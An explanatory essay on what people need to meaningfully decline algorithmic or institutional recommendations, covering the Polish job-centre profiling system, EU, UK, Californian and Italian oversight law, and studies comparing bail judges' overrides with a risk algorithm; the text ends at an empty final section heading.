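# Meaningful refusal: what people and organisations need in order to decline an automated or institutional recommendation

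## What it takes to decline a recommendation

Software now helps decide which patient a hospital treats first, who gets a loan, which families a social worker visits, and who waits for trial in jail. In many such cases a person still makes the final decision and is allowed to disagree with the software. Legislators and employers treat this permission as a safeguard against error, but whether it protects anyone also depends on other conditions, including how much time the person has, what a supervisor will think, and whether the office acts on a refusal. Much the same is true when the instruction comes from an institution without any software involved.

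Between 2014 and 2019, counsellors in Poland's job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The counsellor interviewed each applicant and chose the answers from fixed lists. The system combined these answers with details such as age, gender and disability, 24 data points in all, and produced a profile, which determined what help the person could apply for. About two thirds of applicants were in the second profile, which got the most resources. Around 30 per cent were in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic disease or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them. The counsellor made the final decision to accept or refuse each result on screen.

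Staff refused just under 1 in 100 profiles, according to early statistics in *Poland*, an account by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. This was mostly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but they also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues report in *Time to Question if We Should* that staff accepted 99.4 per cent of profiles, including some they knew to be wrong.

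### Terms

A recommendation is an output of software or an institution, such as a score, a classification, a proposed decision or an instruction, that a person has to consider before acting. The profile on the counsellor's screen is a recommendation, and the counsellor is the reviewer, the person who receives it and may accept or decline it. Declining a recommendation means not following it, in any form and for any reason. Overriding is narrower and means making a decision contrary to a system's output in a case one has authority to decide. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers decline.

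The default is what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Friction is the extra time, writing, approval or effort needed to make one choice rather than another. For example, Polish counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it.

A refusal is nominal if people have formal permission to decline but cannot use it in practice. It is practical if they can decline in time, with effect and without undue burden. The Polish permission looks mostly nominal, and the reasons staff gave are better evidence for that than the low override rate, which also leaves out informal workarounds. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to correct it openly and sometimes worked around it instead, for example through the answers they entered. This may have helped the applicant at the desk,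 but it left no record from which the ministry could learn that the scoring was wrong.

### Three different acts

A counsellor who thinks the scoring is unfair could refuse in three different ways, though people often speak of refusal as one thing.

She could decide the case differently and move the applicant to another profile. That applicant would get a better result, but the formula would treat the next one as before.

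She could refuse to take part and tell her manager that she will not run profiling interviews. Work refusal, a worker's legally protected decision not to do a task believed to be dangerous, is a refusal of this kind. So is conscientious objection, which means declining to take part in a lawful act because it conflicts with one's moral or religious convictions. Neither requires authority over the case, but the case remains and may well pass to a colleague who accepts the recommendation.

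Or she could report the problem to someone able to act on it, which is whistleblowing when the matter is suspected wrongdoing or danger. The applicant in front of her would still leave with the wrong profile, but reporting can lead to changes in the formula itself. Pressure on the formula, rather than individual overrides, ended the Polish system. AlgorithmWatch describes how the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, used freedom of information law to obtain the scoring rules. The state audit office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have defined what data the tool used. The government then decided to scrap it.

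Staff may be free to do one of these things but risk dismissal for another, so a claim that they "can refuse" means little unless it is clear which ones they can do.

### The steps a refusal must pass

To correct only the case in front of her, the counsellor has to notice that the profile is wrong. She needs the authority to change it, enough time, and another decision to put in its place. She also has to accept any personal consequences of declining, and the office has to act on her decision.

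Definitions in the research literature tend to cover the early part of this chain. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) describes intervention as the work of someone with the competence and authority to change an output. Wagner and colleagues (2025) also ask what options and data reviewers get, whether they have enough time, and what liability they carry.

Each step can fail while the formal right to decline remains, and in Poland nearly all of them failed somewhere. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes the case in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The display made it hard for counsellors to judge whether a profile suited the applicant. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so their counsellors could not freely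 use the authority that national rules gave them. Workloads were excessive. Delobelle and colleagues note that the system also recorded each time a counsellor overruled it. Such a record need not lead to retaliation, meaning dismissal, discipline, a worse schedule or other harm imposed because someone declined or reported, but a counsellor who expects retaliation will behave much as if it did.

The final step, and the easiest to overlook, is having an alternative to the recommendation. Job centres were short of money, so a counsellor who moved someone out of the third profile could not create a training place for them. More generally, an organisation needs the staff, skills and procedure to make a decision without the recommendation, or declining it only causes a delay.

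To see how the losses accumulate, suppose an office handles 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and every reviewer has the authority on paper to override any recommendation.

| Stage (invented figures) | Wrong recommendations still on course for correction | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations arrive | 50 | – |
| Reviewers notice the error | 20 | 30 |
| They have time and an alternative | 15 | 5 |
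| They dare to decline | 9 | 6 |
| The refusal stands | 6 | 3 |

So 44 of the 50 errors get through, even though everyone in the office had the right to stop them. Fixing only one part of the process would still let most errors through. If reviewers noticed all 50 errors and the later proportions stayed the same, 15 refusals would stand and 35 errors would get through. If the office instead removed every obstacle that comes after noticing an error, 20 refusals would stand and 30 errors would get through. In real offices the stages probably also affect one another, since a reviewer who expects her manager to overrule her has little reason to look carefully.

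Reviewers here refused nine in 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 0.9 per cent. An office would report the same rate if only nine recommendations were wrong and reviewers caught them all, so a low rate alone proves neither negligence nor good software.

The example leaves out refusals of correct recommendations, which can outweigh the benefit. If reviewers also declined 2 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, and those refusals stood, they would add 19 errors while removing six. Whether refusals reduce errors overall therefore depends on how well reviewers can tell which recommendations to decline.

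### Why rules ask for a reviewer, and Green's objection

Lawmakers want a person involved in these decisions for three reasons. The first is local knowledge. Judges, teachers and social workers apply general policy to particular people. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) points out that algorithms follow rules fixed in advance and cannot adapt to unforeseen circumstances. The second is responsibility, because a person affected by a decision should be able to find somebody who made it and can answer for it. The third is scale. A careless counsellor harms her own clients, whereas a fault in a national scoring formula affects every job centre at once, and Delobelle and colleagues observe that it may do so invisibly. But discretion also lets in bias and inconsistency, which is a large part of why governments bought the software.

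Green gave the first full statement of what goes wrong when rules rely on the reviewer. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, among them laws, draft laws, official guidance and the manuals of contested risk assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that the human decision-maker keeps discretion. Seven ask for human involvement that is "meaningful", without defining it precisely. (What such laws demand of a reviewer in detail is a separate matter.)

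His first objection is empirical. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. They follow wrong advice from automated systems without checking it adequately, a tendency known as automation bias, and when they do depart from the advice they often make things worse. He also gives a structural reason to expect this. An agency typically adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to judge whether its predictions are good, which can be harder than making them.

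The second objection is that an ineffective safeguard makes a doubtful system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

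An ineffective safeguard also shifts blame to lower-ranking staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. On this view, a nominal power to refuse can be worse than none, because whoever holds it can be blamed for choices that vendors and agency heads made.

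Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify in writing that it suits the decision, give evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public or democratic approval. He does not propose removing the human. In his view, if officials trust an algorithm only if staff override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. That seems right for faults an agency already knows about. It helps less with an unusual case that no prior review would have caught, where the staff member handling it may be the only one able to see the problem.

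There is also some evidence on the other side. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish job centres, argues that earlier research concentrated on reviewers' mental limits and neglected their surroundings. It finds that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology all shape what frontline staff do. The distinction matters for remedies, because protecting reviewers from their managers will achieve little if most errors go unnoticed, and more training in spotting errors will not help reviewers who notice them but keep quiet.

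### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS paper, published in September 2025, allows for both kinds of failure. It describes twelve assumptions about human oversight as mistaken or too optimistic, and most of them relate to a link in the chain.

Four assumptions affect whether a reviewer can see an error. Designers assume that a system will operate only in the conditions they planned for, and that it will hand control to a person when a case is unusual. Many systems have no way to hand over control, so the reviewer gets no signal when she needs one. Automation can also affect human judgment, although people assume it doesn't. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from software, and their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong. Explanations don't reliably help either, contrary to the fourth assumption. In an experiment with 220 clinicians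 choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did damage when they came with simple, easily read explanations.

Organisations make another four assumptions about reviewers' power and readiness to act, namely that reviewers have authority, have a workable way to override, know what to do and are able to do it. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence. Reviewers can also be unable to act when they have to take over at the last moment, as with the distracted safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

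Reviewers are also assumed to have what the EDPS calls "fitting intentions", a commitment to reducing risk for the people affected. In Robodebt, for example, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, staff had the power and the understanding to stop faulty debt notices, but management wanted a high volume of notices.

The remaining three, about the arrangement as a whole, are that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, that people and machines together do better than either alone, and that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. The last is close to Green's second objection. The paper's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose providers counted on doctors to catch unsafe treatment advice, though many had neither the time nor the tools to challenge it.

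These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. Several, most plainly the Uber driver's, involve inattention rather than an attempt to decline anything. The EDPS also takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: a means to intervene, access to relevant information, the agency to override, and fitting intentions. All four describe the reviewer's position up to the moment she decides, so they don't cover a manager reversing her decision the next morning, which is how the invented office lost three of its nine refusals.

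## What oversight laws require of the person who reviews

Laws that rely on a human reviewer mostly require that a person be involved and have the authority to change the outcome. Few give the reviewer enough time to think, or protect her job if she disagrees with the software.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. It divides the duty of oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

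*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, is mainly about the product. The provider has to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Those people must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. All this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider has some room to argue that less is required.

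The software in Poland's job centres would have met the requirement about overriding, though perhaps not the one about interpretation. But a provider can do nothing about a local manager who forbids overrides.

Article 14 also does not generally require anyone to confirm an output before the deployer acts on it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

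Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The next paragraph preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so the deployer decides how many reviewers to employ and how many cases each of them gets. A regulator could perhaps read "support" to include enough time, but the article does not define the word. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough, though this is a practitioner's impression and not a survey finding. A chart can show who has authority without showing whether that person has ever been able to use it.

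Article 26 also requires the organisation to refuse in some cases. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. This could help a reviewer who finds a fault in the scoring formula rather than in a single case, if her employer takes her report seriously.

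These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, the date is August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

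### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented to it.

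An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process, but whether that works depends largely on what counts as the decision and who made it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this in the SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

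Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. Because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, the Court held that calculating it was already a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA could therefore calculate such scores only under one of the article's exceptions and with the safeguards attached.

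The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision and so would not have to explain the logic of its score to the applicant. The bank could not explain it either, since it generally does not have that information.

A score can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer is formally free to ignore it. This depends on what lenders usually do when a score is low. A bank whose staff nearly always follow a score draws on it just as strongly whether or not the score is accurate.

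The ruling's reach is less clear. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A court that heard different evidence about lending could reach a different result, and the judges gave no figure for how much reliance counts as strong. Their argument about the gap also assumes three parties (an agency, a bank and an applicant), so it does not directly settle cases where an employer scores its own applicants.

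### The UK test and the rejected candidates

UK statute now addresses token human review. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The parallel rule for law enforcement, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), adds that anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

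The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that a person must be able to exercise real influence over a decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not count as meaningfully involved. The ICO's draft guidance is more detailed. According to *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the reviewer must look at the decision while it can still change, be able to alter it, have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account.

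An organisation also has to identify which step counts as the decision, as in the SCHUFA case. The draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital whose software sorts incoming patients by urgency. If nobody is meaningfully involved in the sorting, it is an automated decision. That presumably holds even if a doctor later examines every patient, because some of them will have waited longer than they should.

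The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they use automated tools in recruitment, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that, in practice, they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

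In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button herself. A successful candidate in the same process may have had a proper human decision.

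In such a process, the manager has a fair chance of catching an undeserved green score but almost no chance of catching an undeserved red one. The manager has full authority to overrule a red score but never reads far enough to find a reason to. The employer cannot rely on the specialists who helped design the scoring either. The ICO does not count their work as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides on a particular candidate.

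The ICO reports "frequently" seeing evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates, but this does not measure how often they overturned a score. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells services to recruiters, so the figure is only a rough guide.

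Employers who recognise themselves in these findings can either make sure that someone is meaningfully involved in every decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards for them. The 2025 Act made the second option easier. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* explains that the Act permits fully automated decisions in broader circumstances than before, except where they use special category data, such as information about health. Candidates can challenge the result and ask for a human review, but until one does, UK law often allows the employer to do without a reviewer. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in spring 2026, with a final version due later in the year, according to the law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*.

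### California and Italy

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", limits how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a broader bill the year before, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to an account in the National Law Review, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

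SB 947 would give a reviewer's refusal more effect than the AI Act does. Article 14 of the Act enables a reviewer to override an output, but it does not stop her manager from reinstating it. Under SB 947, the employer would have to find other grounds for the decision.

The law allows the reviewer to check an output against the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse scanner wrongly records a worker as idle for two hours and the software recommends a warning. The reviewer can corroborate the recommendation by opening the scanner log and seeing the two idle hours. The law also accepts witness interviews or the worker's personnel file as corroboration, but does not require the reviewer to use them.

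Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. An analysis for the California Legislature describes one in which a human reviewer had to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever the employer used an output to assist in such a decision. A later analysis describes a version that required the investigation only when the employer relied primarily on the output. According to the National Law Review, the signed law requires only corroboration.

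The law does not define "primarily relies", so employers have an incentive to describe a score as one factor among several. SB 947 partly counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the rules on review and notice. Workers under a union contract can lose these protections if the contract explicitly waives them and meets certain other conditions.

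Enforcement is weak, as a second National Law Review article argues. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a dismissed worker cannot recover lost wages under the Act, which also excludes gig workers.

Italy's sanction is much heavier than California's, which is a fine that a large company would hardly notice. Legislative Decree No. 179 of 7 October 2026, in force from 23 October, covers final decisions on hiring, changing or ending someone's employment, discipline and performance assessments. According to a law firm's summary, Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026), an employer that uses AI may not base these decisions solely on automated processing. They need "effective and independent human decision-making", and a decision taken without it, including a dismissal, is null and void. An employer that cannot show a real review therefore risks having its decision voided. Courts will have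 to decide what "effective and independent" means in practice, for instance whether review by a junior manager who never departs from the software is enough.

However, the decree excludes recruitment and candidate selection, even when this ends a candidate's application. A person must make the final decision to hire, but the decree allows software to remove most of the applicants before then. The ICO found the least human attention at this screening stage. Those applicants can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the article covers.

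### Refusal by the person affected

People affected by these decisions may also want to refuse, either by keeping software from deciding their case or by asking a human to review it. Article 22 can help with both. The CJEU reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so people do not have to opt out. This is a considerable advantage, because an opt-out helps only those who know that it exists and that software is deciding their case.

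Where an organisation relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent, the individual has a right to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision, but she has to ask, usually after the software has decided. The consent exception can also leave her with little real choice, since someone who badly needs a loan may not feel able to refuse consent. Italy's decree removes this problem for employees by requiring a human decision even if they consent to an automated one.

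Asking for a human brings in another reviewer, who may also be short of time or nervous of her manager. European guidance quoted by the ICO requires the reviewer to have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and to assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the applicant supplies. New information is probably the best reason to expect a different result, but the applicant can supply it only if she knows what went wrong. OQ knew her score but could not find out what had lowered it.

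Some newer rules address this lack of information. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them. SB 947 requires an employer to give a worker written notice and, on request, a description of her data, but only after the employer has relied primarily on software to discipline or dismiss her.

A more philosophical objection is that people can be offered a choice that is largely empty. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, develops this objection from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work on big decisions. A person "opts", in this sense, when they face a life-changing and often irreversible choice as their own and are aware of the life they are giving up. Someone who "drifts" reaches the same future through inertia or procedure. Ji argues that AI can make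 drifting look like opting. For example, a system ranks career paths or assesses a person's fit for a profession, and the person then accepts, applies or fails to appeal. They appear to have chosen, but the system had already shaped which futures seemed realistic, on terms they could not examine.

Ji applies a similar criticism to research on recourse, which studies how people can reverse an unfavourable automated decision. This research usually takes admission, credit or a job as the goal and leaves out how that goal came to seem worth pursuing. Ji also thinks debates about human oversight focus too much on the professional using the system, when the person being judged also needs room to question the decision.

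The argument is about careers and life plans, not legal opt-outs, and it is conceptual, so it cannot show how often requests for human review fail. It would also apply to schools, parents and careers advisers, who have always influenced which futures seem realistic, unless AI does so more opaquely or on a larger scale. An applicant can also benefit when a bank corrects her file and lends her the money, even if she has not opted, in Ji's demanding sense. But the worry does apply to one common situation, in which a rejected candidate asks for a human, gets someone who reads the same score on the same dashboard, and so gains very little from using her right.

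### Time, workload and job security

None of these laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. Suppose a hiring manager has eight hours to review 400 applications. She has the training, the authority to change any result and access to all the candidates' answers, but even without breaks she has only 72 seconds per candidate. Formally she looks like a proper reviewer, yet she will probably do what the manager in the ICO's case study did.

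The UK test deals with this indirectly. Because the ICO requires meaningful involvement in every decision, an employer whose managers cannot read the applications will fail the test, whatever its policy. The Polish counsellors who accepted profiles because they lacked time would probably fail it too. But failing affects the organisation's legal position and does not give the reviewer a right to more time. Italy's decree requires employers to consider AI's effect on production rates and the organisation of work when they assess health and safety risks. This requirement could cover an overloaded reviewer, though it is meant to protect workers rather than the quality of their decisions.

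The reviewer's job security gets even less attention, though the ICO raised it in a 2019 blog post. Reviewers should have authority to override the system and be confident that they will not be penalised for doing so, the post said, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The four conditions that Burges Salmon lists from the 2026 draft do not include protection from penalty. SB 947 prohibits retaliation against employees who exercise their rights under it, complain, allege a violation or cooperate with an investigation. As the second National Law Review article summarises it, this list does not specifically mention a reviewer who declines to corroborate a dismissal. She might be covered if she alleged a violation, but perhaps not if she only told her manager that the evidence was poor. Italy's word "independent" could be read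 to protect her, and the EU's Platform Work Directive and California's AB 1979 address people who override software more directly.

Lawmakers have some reasons to be cautious here. A fixed minimum review time would suit few kinds of decision, and a reviewer could meet it by leaving a file open. Protecting everyone who overrides software would also protect those who do it badly, and none of the provisions described here requires an organisation to check whether its reviewers' refusals are usually right.

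## Whether reviewers can tell which recommendations to decline

A reviewer with enough time, real authority and a secure job can still make decisions worse by declining the wrong recommendations. Her organisation will not notice this if it only counts how often she declines.

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and reviewers in each office decline 50.

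| Invented figures | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct decision: 890 in office A, 855 in office B | Good advice rejected: 10 in A, 45 in B |
| Recommendation is wrong | Error gets through: 60 in A, 95 in B | Error corrected: 40 in A, 5 in B |

Reviewers in both offices override 5 per cent of 1,000 recommendations. Without reviewers, each office would make 100 errors. With them, office A makes 70 and office B makes 140. The reviewers in B would have done just as well by picking 50 files at random, since one in ten of all recommendations is wrong and so is one in ten of those they refuse.

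If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, refusals help only when more than half of the declined recommendations were wrong. Often the harms differ. If accepting a wrong recommendation does harm *a* and declining a right one does harm *d*, declining reduces expected harm when the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds *d* / (*a* + *d*). When accepting a wrong recommendation does nine times as much harm as declining a right one, the threshold is one in ten, and office B breaks even with its five corrections and 45 false alarms.

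### Following too much and too little

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the software did not flag it, as when a pilot relies on cockpit alerts and stops checking for problems. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, such as by ordering an invasive test the patient does not need. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

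A review of earlier research gives some idea of when people rely too much on automated recommendations (automation bias) and when they rely too little (aversion). Complex tasks and time pressure seem to increase overreliance. People rely less on software that repeats a mistake, and more on software whose output they can partly control. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as identifying a disease or a machine fault, where a person could in principle find the right answer. They have mostly found aversion in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales or rearrests, where even the best forecast is often wrong. A reviewer will see many of these forecasts fail, which tells her little about whether she could do better.

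People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research by the economist Albright, who compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even though the predicted risk stayed the same, and lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge. She may have read the file carefully and still prefer the choice she can defend later.

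Making reviewers more answerable to the public does not necessarily help them judge which recommendations to decline. Some experiments suggest that accountability reduces automation bias. But *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who reoffended or missed court changed little.

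### How to measure a judge's overrides

The same economists produced the most detailed evidence that many reviewers resemble those in office B. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The *Review of Economic Studies* published their article in 2025, with the same main result.

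A bail judge in this city decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under the law, she should release most people while minimising misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again). She receives a report with two risk scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation to release or detain. She can override the recommendation for any reason. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

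It is hard to say whether these overrides were mistakes. A judge may override because she is more lenient than the people who designed the algorithm, which is a disagreement about policy, not an error of prediction. The evidence is also incomplete, because a defendant in jail cannot miss court, so nobody learns whether he would have if released.

To set leniency aside, the authors compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 85 of every 100 defendants, her competitor is the algorithm releasing the 85 with the lowest scores. The measure is

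Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the judge's release rate),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who go on to commit misconduct. A positive result means that the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate.

The judge's rate comes from court records. The algorithm's rate is harder to estimate, because the algorithm would release some people whom she detained. The authors used the shift rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that the judges on a given shift see similar defendants. They took everyone at or below a certain risk score and plotted the share each judge released against the share of those released who committed misconduct. Some judges released nearly all of the group. Extending the line through the plotted points to a release rate of 100 per cent gives an estimate of what would have happened if everyone in the group had been released.

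The estimate was 13.8 per cent for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7 per cent for all defendants. The authors repeated this at other cut-offs until they had a comparison for every judge's release rate, then corrected for chance variation among judges.

### What the bail study found

Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average across the system, an increase of about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of defendants at random. This estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

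Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, compared with an expected 14.7 per cent if judges had released everyone. The judges must therefore have detained people who were, on average, safer than those they released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents in total, roughly 15 per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free to commit them.

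The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second. Results for individual judges were too imprecise to classify each judge reliably, so the authors compared two rough groups: judges who were at least 90 per cent likely to be worse than the algorithm, and everyone else.

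The better group did not override the algorithm less often than the other group. The two groups did not differ detectably in experience, gender, race, party or legal training, although former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Both groups responded in almost the same way to facts that the algorithm already used, such as whether the defendant was on probation.

The authors then built a model of each group to predict its decisions from those facts alone. Both models did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the two groups therefore seems to come from information that the algorithm did not have.

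The weaker judges used this information badly. They were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial staff, which did predict it, and they reacted to irrelevant events. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

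In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and money. They also more often released people on condition that they accept supervision or treatment for addiction, and set cash bail less often. Some of their advantage could come from what they ordered rather than from predicting who was dangerous, since a defendant who gets treatment may behave better because of it.

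The judges may have had different aims from the algorithm, so the researchers tested this by counting only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only violent ones, and by weighting offences by their cost to society. The results were similar each time. About a third of judges did produce smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk of misconduct, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

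The objection is stronger for sentencing than for bail. Bail law in this city has one narrow purpose, whereas a sentencing judge may legitimately consider several aims, most of which a risk score leaves out. The authors acknowledge that their comparison is harder to make for sentencing.

### Other comparisons

Angelova and colleagues also cite research from hiring and medicine. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode recommendations hired worse employees. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by how much patients stood to benefit. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, possibly because they know more.

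In retail, store managers can improve on automatic stock orders because they consider things the software ignores, such as the cost of handling goods in the shop. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) mentions this in its review, alongside several cases of harmful overrides. Managers have a wider aim and more information than the software, so their refusals can look like errors to anyone who measures only what the software was designed to optimise.

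### The hotline with the faulty scores

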